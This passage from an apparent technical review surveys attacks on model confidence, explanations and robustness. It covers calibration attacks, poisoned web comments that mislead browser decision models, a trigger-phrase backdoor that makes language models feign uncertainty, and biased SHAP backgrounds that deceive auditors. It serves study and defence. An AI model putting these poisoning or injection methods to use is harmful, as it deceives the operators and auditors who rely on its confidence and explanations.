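| ViT, Caltech-101 | 13.7% | 42.6% | 8.1% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
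| ViT, traffic signs | 4.0% | 45.9% | 2.9% | 51.9% | 45.4% |

The overconfidence attack lowered the calibration error in four of the six rows. These models were right more often than their confidence implied, so raising their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. The attack could still do harm. On Caltech-101, it raised ResNet-50's average confidence to 99.2%, so a rule that refers low-confidence predictions to staff would have missed most of the model's mistakes.

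In theory, maximum miscalibration can do much more damage than it did here. If a classifier with K classes is right on a share q of inputs, the attacker can at best lower its confidence to about 1/K when it is right and raise it to 1 when it is wrong. The calibration error is then

q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K,

which is about 99% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their way of lowering confidence probably contributed too, because it aims for a tie between the top two classes, and two tied classes can each have a probability of almost 50%.

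Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, a ten-point decrease took 8.5 queries on average and a ten-point increase took 36.5. For the vision transformer, the averages were 20 queries for the decrease and 884 for the increase.

These attacks were also harder to detect than attacks that change the answer. On CIFAR-100, one detector scored 100 at separating images altered by an ordinary black-box attack from clean ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 70.5 for the underconfidence attack and 52.3 for the overconfidence attack.

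### Defences that change the output or the training

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against maximum miscalibration. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct calibration, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Adversarial Attack Against Attackers (AAA) changes the output scores to mislead attackers who query the model. Obadinma and colleagues also proposed two defences. One is adversarial training on examples from calibration attacks. The other, compression scaling, moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. The table gives ResNet-50's calibration error after the attack.

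| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 39.7% | 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 50.4% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 43.1% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| AAA | 22.5% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Compression scaling | 21.8% | 6.5% | 9.7% |

Temperature scaling hardly helped, which is unsurprising because it uses a single constant to correct a model's general overconfidence or underconfidence. Maximum miscalibration shifts confidence in right and wrong answers in opposite directions, and one constant cannot correct both shifts.

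Compression scaling did best on two of the three datasets, but its low calibration error may be misleading. After the attack, many wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones. If compression keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence, it raises the average confidence closer to the model's accuracy but still ranks those wrong answers above right ones. Staff who reviewed the least certain cases first would still see mostly correct answers.

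Ordinary adversarial training worked better than the version designed for calibration attacks, although it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it makes a special defence unnecessary. For a problem with two classes, they derive the probability α that an adversarially trained model should assign to a class whose true probability is z:

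α = z − β(2z − 1),

where β is how far an attacker can shift the model's probability. If z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model should report 0.82. Training makes the model cautious because confident mistakes on altered examples are costly. An attacker who wants to make it overconfident therefore has further to push.

The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium. To test the idea on real networks, Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection. They measured signed calibration error, which is positive when a model is underconfident. Before any attack, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident. The researchers consider the results for one of the 15 CIFAR-10 models unreliable. Attacks moved the signed error of the other 14 by 5 to 18 points towards underconfidence or 7 to 15 points towards overconfidence. For the eight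 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the shifts were 8 to 14 points towards underconfidence or 9 to 27 points towards overconfidence.

A model whose calibration changes little under attack can still be poorly calibrated. One of the steadiest CIFAR-10 models had a signed error of 39% on clean images, 44% after the underconfidence attack and 29% after the overconfidence attack. The error on clean images alone would be a serious problem for an operator who relied on the model's confidence.

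Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off when they compared ordinary and adversarially trained models in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. On ImageNet, changing each pixel by less than 1% of its range raised an ordinary ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. With adversarial training, the strongest attack of this size raised it only from 9.0% to 13.5%. On CIFAR-10, an attack raised an ordinary model's error from 3.1% to 18.8%, but the adversarially trained model's error was higher than that even without an attack, at 20.7%.

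### Certified limits on calibration error

Both studies measured particular attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. Emde and colleagues therefore tried to calculate the worst case. They used Gaussian smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. It guarantees that, within a certain distance of the original image, the answer stays the same and confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They then had to combine the guarantees for single predictions into a limit for the whole set.

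An exact limit is easy to calculate for the Brier score, another measure of confidence. In the version used here, the score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, confidence falls to its lower limit for every right answer and rises to its upper limit for every wrong one. For example, if a right answer has confidence 0.9 and a lower limit of 0.7, an attack can raise its squared difference from (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The limit is exact because the worst cases for single predictions add up.

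Expected calibration error is harder to maximise because each gap depends on all the predictions in a bin. An underconfident right answer and an overconfident wrong one can cancel out if they share a bin, so the attacker must also consider which bin each prediction falls in. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, choosing a confidence and a bin for every prediction, and solve it approximately. Their solver found errors up to about 20 points higher than a simpler search did. But an approximate solver can miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst case, not a guaranteed limit.

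They then fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on attacks aimed at calibration. For image changes with a total size of up to 1.0, the estimated worst-case error was 47.1%, compared with 56.4% with ordinary adversarial training. With a limit of 0.05, it fell only from 10.9% to 10.0%. On ImageNet the gains were one or two per cent. These results are more favourable to specialised training than those of Obadinma and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, attacks and measures. A model with a worst-case error of 47% still has little practical protection.

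### Confidence on poisoned web pages

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose actions for browser software. These "decision models" return a choice and a probability without first writing out their reasoning, which makes them fast. The study covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Microsoft's Decision-1 and two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev.

The researchers built 1,440 artificial web pages, each with a few numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four answer buttons. The tasks ranged from comparing two numbers to calculating percentages, at eight levels of difficulty. Every page had a clean version and two poisoned ones that differed only in the comment. One poisoned comment stated a false conclusion, and the other misinterpreted the evidence. For example, on a page that showed A = 2 and B = 3, with the task of clicking "True" if A is greater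 than B, the first comment claimed that someone had verified that A > B, and the second claimed that A stood for −2 and B for −3.

| Model | Calibration error, clean | False conclusion | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 2.2% | 47.2% | 41.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 52.8% |
| Luna Decisions | 3.4% | 45.7% | 11.8% |
| Decision-1 | 3.3% | 46.9% | 38.6% |

Unlike the calibration attacks on images, these comments also changed the models' answers. False conclusions lowered Jev 1.13's accuracy from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence only from 93.0% to 83.4%. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore came from new mistakes that the model's confidence did not reflect. Average confidence rose in only one of the eight combinations of model and comment, Luna Decisions with false conclusions.

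The two low figures in the table have different causes. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted false conclusions and still chose correctly 80.5% of the time. Luna Decisions was right on only 45.0% of the pages with false evidence, but its average confidence also dropped to 54.8%, which would have given an operator some warning.

In most of the other cases, confidence was a poor warning of errors. Jev 1.13 answered 1,365 tasks correctly on clean pages. False conclusions made it get 838 of these wrong, and its confidence was at least 80% in 631 of them. Sending every choice with confidence below 80% to a person would have caught only 207 of the 838 errors, about a quarter.

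When told to ignore outside information, Jev 1.13 chose the attacker's answer on 10.1% of poisoned pages, down from 61.6%, but Luna Decisions still chose it on 41.7%. This instruction would be useless for a task such as summarising a discussion, where the model has to use the comments. Three of the four models were misled by false evidence more often when told to weigh the comments cautiously.

A little reasoning helped much more. On a sample of 48 tasks with the cautious instruction, Luna Decisions answered 38.5% of the poisoned versions correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model but wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning on average, answered 95.8% correctly, though it took 1.94 seconds instead of 0.29. With only 48 tasks, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

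The study used artificial pages, and its attacker knew the correct answer and could tailor a comment to it. Real pages contain more text that could distract from a false claim or support it. The study is good evidence that low calibration error on clean pages does not carry over to poisoned ones, but its percentages are not estimates for ordinary browsing.

### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far targeted fixed models, so their damage was temporary, although a false comment can mislead every model that reads the page until someone deletes it. None of these experiments measured whether an attack can leave a model's confidence less reliable on clean inputs.

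At least two experiments have used poisoned training data to change a model's confidence. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger, such as a short inserted phrase. For questions with the trigger, training pushed the model to spread its probability evenly over all the options, while a second objective preserved its original answer. With six options, an almost even spread leaves the top answer with little more than 17% confidence.

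The attack with the inserted phrase succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B. These rates may overstate the effect, because any increase in uncertainty, however small, counted as a success. The effect mostly carried over to medical questions, but the attack succeeded on only 57.2% of them for Mistral-7B.

The change persists because it is in the model's parameters, but it is a backdoor, not a general loss of calibration. Because accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed about the same, Zeng and colleagues concluded that those questions were unaffected, but accuracy alone cannot establish this. Their attacker also controlled the training objective, which someone who only contributes data to a company's training set does not.

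The other experiment, from 2023, was by a different group whose first author is also named Zeng. As Obadinma and colleagues describe it, the attack poisoned training data to make a model highly confident around chosen inputs unlike anything in its normal training data. A reliable model should be unsure about such inputs. This attack, too, targeted selected inputs rather than confidence in general.

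An outsider who controls only some labels might still cause a general shift in a model's confidence. Ledda and colleagues restate a standard result that ordinary training, in the ideal case, makes a model's probabilities match how often each label occurs for a given input. If an attacker flipped 30% of the labels for a type of payment that is always honest, the model would still classify such payments as honest, but its confidence would fall from about 100% towards 70%. This prediction is theoretical, but it means that label flipping can have effects that accuracy figures don't show. In the experiments on device traffic, two decision trees kept the same accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong, but their confidence may have changed considerably.

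TENT and similar adaptation methods, which deliberately raise a model's confidence, are another possible route to a lasting shift.

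## Experiments on explanations

An attacker can change the explanation of a decision without touching the model, because many explanation methods compare the decision with a separate set of data. If an operator's explanations get worse, the cause can therefore be the model, the comparison data or the choice of method.

### What each kind of explanation is computed from

A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find the point for age 50, software takes a reference dataset of N rows, sets the age in every row to 50, leaves the other features alone and averages the outputs:

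PD(50) = (1/N) Σ f(row i with age set to 50),

where f is the model.

A feature attribution divides the output for one input among its features. SHAP, a widely used method, compares the input with a background dataset. It treats a feature as absent by filling in values from background rows, measures how much the output changes when the real value returns, and averages this over combinations of the other features. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.001 for every euro of a payment. For a payment of €500, the amount contributes 0.4 if the average background payment is €100, but only 0.1 if the average is €400. (These numbers are illustrative.)

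A counterfactual states what would have to change for a decision to be different. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been €4,000 higher. The method looks for the change that requires the least effort from the person, and this effort is called the cost of recourse. The basic version needs only the model and the person's own data. Other versions also use stored examples, such as the most similar past applicant whom the model would approve.

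Poisoned training data change the model and therefore its explanations. Tampering with the reference or background data changes the explanations without changing the model. A provider, such as a bank that explains its own refusals, can also run several explanation methods and pick the most convenient answer. Of these three, only poisoned training data change the model's decisions, so accuracy tests cannot reveal the other two.

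### Bending a partial dependence curve

In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) altered the reference dataset and left the model unchanged. The model never learns from the altered rows, although later papers describe the attack as poisoning training data. The attacker is a developer who wants to deceive an auditor who has no access to the original data.

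One version of the attack uses a genetic algorithm, as some of the Thutmose searches did, but the candidates are whole copies of the dataset. The algorithm adds random noise to the copies, swaps columns between them and keeps those whose curves are closest to the one the attacker wants. This version works on any model because it uses only the model's outputs. The other version calculates how a small change to each value in the dataset would move the curve, and adjusts the values accordingly. It is faster and more accurate but works only on models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. Neither version changes the feature that the curve describes.

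The attack works through interactions between features. If a model gives age more weight in patients with high blood pressure, lowering the blood pressure values in the dataset flattens the curve for age. In a model without interactions, changes to the other columns can only move the whole curve up or down.

Baniecki and colleagues measured distortion as the average squared difference between the old and new curves, usually after subtracting each curve's average so that only changes in shape count. In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, a curve has the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and an attacker flattens it to 0.4 throughout. The average is still 0.4, so an auditor who compared only the averages would miss the change, but the points have moved by 0.12 on average, and the average squared difference is 0.02.

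The experiments used a synthetic dataset and records of heart patients. The table shows how far the genetic algorithm could move the curve for age in models that predict heart attacks. The last column is the square root of the reported distortion, which gives a typical shift in percentage points.

| Model | Distortion (millionths) | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2 | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.4 points |
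| Gradient boosting | 77 | 0.9 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 133 | 1.2 points |
| Support vector machine | 451 | 2.1 points |
| Neural network | 501 | 2.2 points |
| Decision tree | 798 | 2.8 points |

These shifts are small, but they can matter if the curve is already nearly flat. The researchers altered two other features to make the support vector machine's predictions appear either to rise or to fall with age. In another example, they altered three features and obtained two values for the effect of sex from the same model, one of about 0.5, which suggests no bias, and one of about 0.7, which suggests strong bias.

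Baniecki and colleagues conclude that complex models are more vulnerable. Their gradient boosting results support this, since the distortion on the heart data grew from 1 to 321 millionths as the number of trees increased from 10 to 320. For random forests, however, the distortion fell from 62 to 13 millionths.

They also report that the data in these examples changed little. The average Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, was between 0.021 and 0.027. The attack left most features alone, so if the average includes them, the altered features changed considerably more than the average. The attacker could also rewrite every row, whereas an outsider who can only add some rows to a reference dataset has much less influence.

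### Choosing the background for SHAP

*Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) extends the approach to SHAP, using healthcare and financial data. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that doesn't alter any rows. A company's model favours one sex, and an auditor asks for a sample of data to find out why. The company chooses genuine rows that make sex look unimportant, while keeping the model's outputs on the sample close to its outputs on the full dataset. The auditor's statistical tests compare only these outputs, so they are unlikely to reveal the selection.

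Across four real datasets, this reduced the attribution of the sensitive feature by up to 90%. In one example with census income data, gender went from having the most negative attribution to sixth place. Laberge and colleagues point out that a company drawing ordinary random samples would need an enormous number of attempts to find one so favourable, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An auditor could prevent the attack by choosing the rows.

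An outsider could try something similar if the operator takes background data from live traffic. The limit on the damage given below is derived here from the definition of SHAP, not taken from the paper. If the model outputs a probability, each background row gives a feature an attribution between −1 and 1, and SHAP averages these over the rows. Someone who supplies a share v of the rows can therefore change any attribution by at most 2v. With 5% of the rows, the limit is 0.10, which could still reorder features whose attributions are close together.

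### Raising the cost of recourse

Poisoned training data can make counterfactuals more demanding by moving the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, start with people whom the model rejects but who are close to the boundary. For each of them, the attack finds the nearest profiles that the model would accept, goes a little further in the same direction, and adds training examples there with the label "rejected". If an income of €40,000 used to be enough for a loan, rejected examples at €42,000 could push the requirement to €43,000. An applicant who earns €36,000 would then need €7,000 more instead of €4,000. (These figures are illustrative.)

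The researchers proved that such examples raise the cost for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. They then tested support vector machines, random forests and neural networks on data about credit, diabetes and crime. They aimed the attack at everyone the model rejected, at one group defined by sex or race, or at a single person. The table shows results for two counterfactual methods, DiCE and FACE. DiCE suggests several different changes, while FACE looks for a path through realistic intermediate profiles. Cost is the sum of the changes to all features, so its values are not comparable between datasets.

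| Model and data | Extra cost for everyone, DiCE, 10% poison | Extra cost for everyone, FACE, 40% poison | Wider gap between groups, DiCE, 40% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, credit | 7.59 | −0.91 | 0.08 |
| Support vector machine, diabetes | 2.23 | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| Support vector machine, crime | 9.45 | 15.24 | 7.51 |
| Random forest, credit | 4.90 | 2.35 | 0.12 |
| Random forest, diabetes | 0.91 | −0.24 | 1.59 |
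| Random forest, crime | 6.85 | 11.17 | 6.96 |
| Neural network, credit | 1.93 | 2.36 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, diabetes | 0.66 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, crime | 6.65 | 11.81 | 10.09 |

With DiCE, 10% poison raised the cost for everyone in all nine cases. FACE needed much more poison, and in three cases the cost fell slightly. Widening the gap between two groups usually took more poison than raising the cost for everyone, probably because the groups overlap and an example aimed at one also affects the other. The attack on individuals also raised their costs, but the researchers tested it only on a neural network with the diabetes data because they had to repeat the whole attack for each person.

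The classifiers became less accurate as the amount of poisoned data grew, and attacks on everyone reduced accuracy more than attacks on a group or one person. An operator who measures accuracy on clean data may therefore notice a broad attack. Filtering the training data is less promising, because two standard outlier detectors missed more of the poisoned examples than random guessing at the true poisoning rate would have.

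The explanations remain correct despite the higher costs. A counterfactual that requires an extra €7,000 correctly describes the retrained model, which now also rejects some people it used to accept. To cause this change, the attacker must control labels as well as features. If a lender labels customers by whether they repay, the attacker would have to take out loans under creditworthy profiles and default on them, which would be difficult to do often enough to supply 10% of a large lender's data.

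There is less evidence about how poisoned training data affects feature attributions. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, Zhang, Gao and Su (2021) developed a poisoning attack that changes the explanations of chosen inputs, and reported that it worked on two real datasets. *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) calculates SHAP values for models of simulated agents after training on poisoned data, and recommends using these values to detect poisoning. But its comparison of clean data with 20% poisoned data gives a p-value of 0.26, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

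*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that uses neither training examples nor reference data. In its federated system, each client sends the server a summary of its explanations, and the server combines these summaries into a shared estimate of which features matter. Malicious clients send summaries that exaggerate one group of features, regardless of their data, while keeping their loss within normal limits.

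### Disagreement without an attack

A change in an explanation is weak evidence of an attack if explanations also vary without an attack. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. The only change in one algorithm's answer was opening a bank account, and in another's it was acquiring other investments. A third changed almost every feature, including the applicant's sex, and another found no answer. A lender could present whichever answer suited it, and the explanation would still be technically correct. It could also change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gave a convenient answer.

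Even a single method can produce inconsistent explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated two sources of variation. The researchers first retrained the model with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept the model fixed while drawing different background samples of 100 rows. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller datasets, while the choice of background rows mattered more on the two larger ones.

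They measured these changes in several ways. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between attributions, captures changes in size. Rank-biased overlap compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. The top-k Jaccard distance compares only the sets of k leading features:

1 − (number of features in both sets)/(number of features in either set).

If the features are amount, country and hour in one run and amount, country and merchant in another, the sets share two of four distinct features, so the distance is 0.5.

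The result depended heavily on the measure used. Hwang and colleagues set a threshold for each measure using randomly generated attributions or rankings. Almost no pairs of runs exceeded the threshold for Euclidean distance. For a transformer, a type of neural network, between 24% and 49% of pairs exceeded the threshold for the top three features, depending on the dataset. The highest figure came from a consumer credit dataset, where the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On the two smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

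Replacing the random background with a few representative points made SHAP much more stable, but its top three features then often differed from those it gave with the full background. Stable explanations can therefore be consistently misleading. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that results from one method cannot show that explanations are stable in general, and that a change seen with one method may come from the method rather than the model.

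A test of an attack therefore needs a baseline for how much explanations ordinarily differ between models, including models retrained on clean data as controls. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses a suitable design for language models. The study fine-tuned 200 copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds, kept those with similar accuracy, and compared explanations only for texts that all of them classified the same way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends reporting how much attributions vary across equally accurate models, or how often each feature ranks in the top k.

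The objection applies more to some of the attacks above than to others. A partial dependence curve has no random component once the model and dataset are fixed, so the altered data must have caused the distortion. In the counterfactual experiments, random variation should lower the cost about as often as it raises it, but the cost rose in 33 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and method when the attack targeted everyone. However, Artelt and colleagues reported each method at a level of poison that had produced a clear increase, so the pattern looks somewhat more consistent than it would at a level fixed in advance.

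### Explanations across retraining

Recent studies have tracked how explanations change over time, but without an attacker. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the first 60% of a series of card transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. The inputs drifted, but tests found no change in the relation between inputs and fraud. For each period, he retrained the detector on all data up to that point and checked whether the original detector's explanations still fitted the new one.

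The check took the five features that an explanation ranked highest, replaced their values with typical ones, and measured how much the detector's score changed. If those features mattered, the score should change. It changed by about 4% for features from fresh explanations, about 3% for features from the original explanations, and 0.2% for five random features. The original explanations retained 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones.

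This gap was already present in the first period and did not grow as the data drifted further, so it may come mostly from replacing one model with another. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed would test this. Without that comparison, the results do not show how much of the gap is due to drift. They also cover only one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out a way to separate changes in the data from changes in the model. It calculates SHAP importance each month for 21 months, for a fixed model and for one retrained monthly. Changes in the fixed model's explanations must come from the data, while the retrained model's explanations also reflect its updates. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares the attributions of an old and a new model to find which features the new one relies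 on more or less. Either method could track a poisoned model and a clean copy through several retrainings to measure how long the damage to explanations lasts.

Keeping explanations up to date can expose them to data from outsiders. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested three ways of adapting SHAP to a changing population. Drawing the background from recent data improved year-to-year stability most consistently. With this method, poisoned applications could distort everyone's explanations for as long as they stayed in the background data, even if the lender never retrained the model.

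## Experiments on resistance to adversarial inputs

Poisoned training data can make a model much easier to fool without making it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Nearly all the experiments on this effect have tested image classifiers, and in most of them the attacker could alter a large part of the training set.

### Measures of robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a set limit:

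robust accuracy = (altered inputs classified correctly)/(all inputs).

The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with:

attack success rate = (correct answers that the alteration turns wrong)/(correct answers before the alteration).

Suppose an intrusion detector classifies 900 of 1,000 connections correctly, and an attacker's alterations make it misclassify 270 of those 900. The attack's success rate is 30%, and robust accuracy is 63% if the alterations don't correct any mistakes. Poisoned data could raise the 270 to 720, which would cut robust accuracy to 18%. The detector would still classify 900 of the unaltered connections correctly, so a dashboard of clean accuracy would show 90% before and after the poisoning. Real evasions would lower that figure only if someone discovered them and corrected their labels.

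Measured robustness depends on which attack the tester chooses, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), an image classifier had a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but about 11.3% against stronger ones.

The guarantee from randomised smoothing, the Gaussian-noise method behind the certified limits on confidence, does not depend on the choice of attack. The most common answer among an input's noisy copies cannot change while the input stays within the certified radius

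r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that the model assigns to the leading class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels. With σ = 0.25, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32, while 60% and 40% give 0.06. The answer is the same in both cases, so accuracy does not reveal the difference. Testers estimate the shares from a sample of noisy copies, which means that the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

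Researchers usually report the average certified radius over a test set, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises this practice. Under the formula, the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 100%, so a few very easy inputs can raise the average while others have almost no protection.

### The 2020 attack on certified defences

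Training for robustness can neutralise poisoned data designed for ordinary training. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, altered the ship images in CIFAR-10 to make an ordinary classifier fail on ships, and its accuracy on them fell from 92.7% to 0.4%. A classifier trained with Gaussian noise scored 88.4% with the same poisoned data and 88.8% with clean data.

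They then designed poison for a defender who trains for robustness. This is a problem with two levels:

choose the poisoned images to minimise R(θ*), where θ* minimises the robust training loss on the clean and poisoned images together.

R is the average certified radius on one target class, and θ* are the parameters that the defender's training produces. Each poisoned image keeps its correct label and must stay close to the original. The attacker trains a model for a few steps on the current poisoned images, estimates how a small change to each image would affect the radius after training, adjusts the images and repeats. The attacker occasionally restarts the model so that the poison also works on models trained from scratch.

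Correctly labelled images can shrink a classifier's certified radius, as a simple case shows. Suppose, for illustration, that a linear classifier separates two equally large classes, with averages of 0 and 10 on a single feature, by a threshold at the midpoint, 5. If the attacker shifts every training example of the lower class down by 2, the threshold moves to 4. A clean test example at 1 is still classified correctly, but its certified radius, the distance to the threshold, falls from 4 to 3. Mehra and colleagues prove that in this linear model, shifting a share α of the class by some amount has the same effect as shifting the whole class by α times that amount. An attacker with a tenth of the class would therefore have to shift those examples by 20 to get the same result.

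In the main experiments, the attacker altered every training image of the target class, about 10% of the training data. The target class was the digit 8 in MNIST, where each pixel could change by at most 10% of its range, and ships in CIFAR-10, where the limit was 3%. The defender used one of three methods: Gaussian noise; MACER, which trains directly for a large certified radius; or SmoothAdv, which combines noise with adversarial training. The table gives averages over five training runs with σ = 0.25. Accuracy is the share of clean test images of the target class that the smoothed classifier gets right.

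| Training and images | Radius, clean data | Radius, poisoned | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, MNIST | 0.896 | 0.325 | 98.9% | 72.0% |
| Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER, MNIST | 0.915 | 0.431 | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| MACER, CIFAR-10 | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv, MNIST | 0.896 | 0.672 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
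| SmoothAdv, CIFAR-10 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Across all the tests, including those with more noise, the radius fell by 25% to 89%, and by more than 30% in 11 of 15 combinations. As a control, the researchers faintly blended other pictures into the target images, within the same pixel limits. This had much less effect, so the damage depended on the choice of alterations, not just on their size.

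A smaller certified radius could mean only that the guarantee has become looser, so Mehra and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an input in many small steps. These attacks showed that the classifiers had become easier to fool. For ships, with Gaussian-noise training and σ = 0.25, the average distance needed to change the answer fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

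The attack could be noticed, because accuracy on the target class fell in every case. Mehra and colleagues did not report accuracy on the other classes. If those were unaffected, the worst case in the table would lower overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points, but the SmoothAdv case on MNIST would lower it by only 0.6 points, even though the radius shrank by a quarter. An operator who tracks accuracy for each class separately would be much more likely to notice the attack.

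The researchers conclude that poisoning can make the guarantees ineffective. The guarantees are still true, because randomised smoothing correctly gives a smaller radius for the poisoned model. An operator who recalculates the radius on trusted images after each retraining would see the reduction, but could miss it by relying on a figure from an earlier model or on test images that the attacker has also altered.

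In a smaller attack, the attacker altered 500 bird pictures, 1% of CIFAR-10, to weaken the protection of one chosen test image. Over five such targets, the average radius of protection fell from 0.63 to 0.26. This attack is closer to what an outsider might manage, but it exposes only one input rather than a whole class.

### Poisoning adversarial training

Tao, Feng and colleagues attacked the more common method of adversarial training in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022). Their poison makes training images easier to classify by strengthening features that help to predict the class but that a small alteration can reverse.

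Suppose a weak clue has an average value of 0.1 for the correct class, and a negative value would point to the wrong one. The defender trains against alterations of up to 0.2. On clean data, these can push the clue to −0.1, so the model learns to ignore it. The attacker raises the clue to 0.3 in the training data. The defender's alterations now reduce it only to 0.1, and the model learns to rely on it. In use, the clue is back at 0.1, and an alteration of 0.2 turns it against the model. (These numbers are illustrative.)

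In the experiments, both the poison and the later attacks could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. The attacker altered every training image but left the labels correct. The experiments used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy.

| Images | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
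| House numbers | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Clean accuracy rose on all four datasets, so an operator who monitored only clean accuracy would think the new model was better. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) confirms on CIFAR-100 that stronger poisoning of this kind lowers robust accuracy further.

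Tao and colleagues prove that training against alterations twice as large as the attacker's is always enough to restore the intended robustness. In practice, smaller alterations were enough. On poisoned CIFAR-10, training against alterations of about 5.5% of the pixel range brought robust accuracy back to 48.6%, with a clean accuracy of 80.0%. The defender needs to know roughly how large the poison's alterations are, and training against larger alterations is harder.

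The attacker also has to poison most of the training data. Against a PGD attack, the CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 37.6% when all its training images were poisoned, 47.0% when 60% were, and 50.6% when 20% were, the same as with no poisoning. Someone who publishes a whole dataset could carry out the poisoning attack, but an outsider who contributes a few per cent of a company's data probably could not.

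### Deferred poisoning

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, tried to weaken ordinary classifiers without disturbing their accuracy. Their poison increases the curvature of the model's loss around each input. Where the loss is nearly flat, an alteration of size h raises it by about ½ch², where c is the curvature. With h = 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01, while a curvature of 200 raises it by 1. The loss on the unaltered input can be the same in both cases. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

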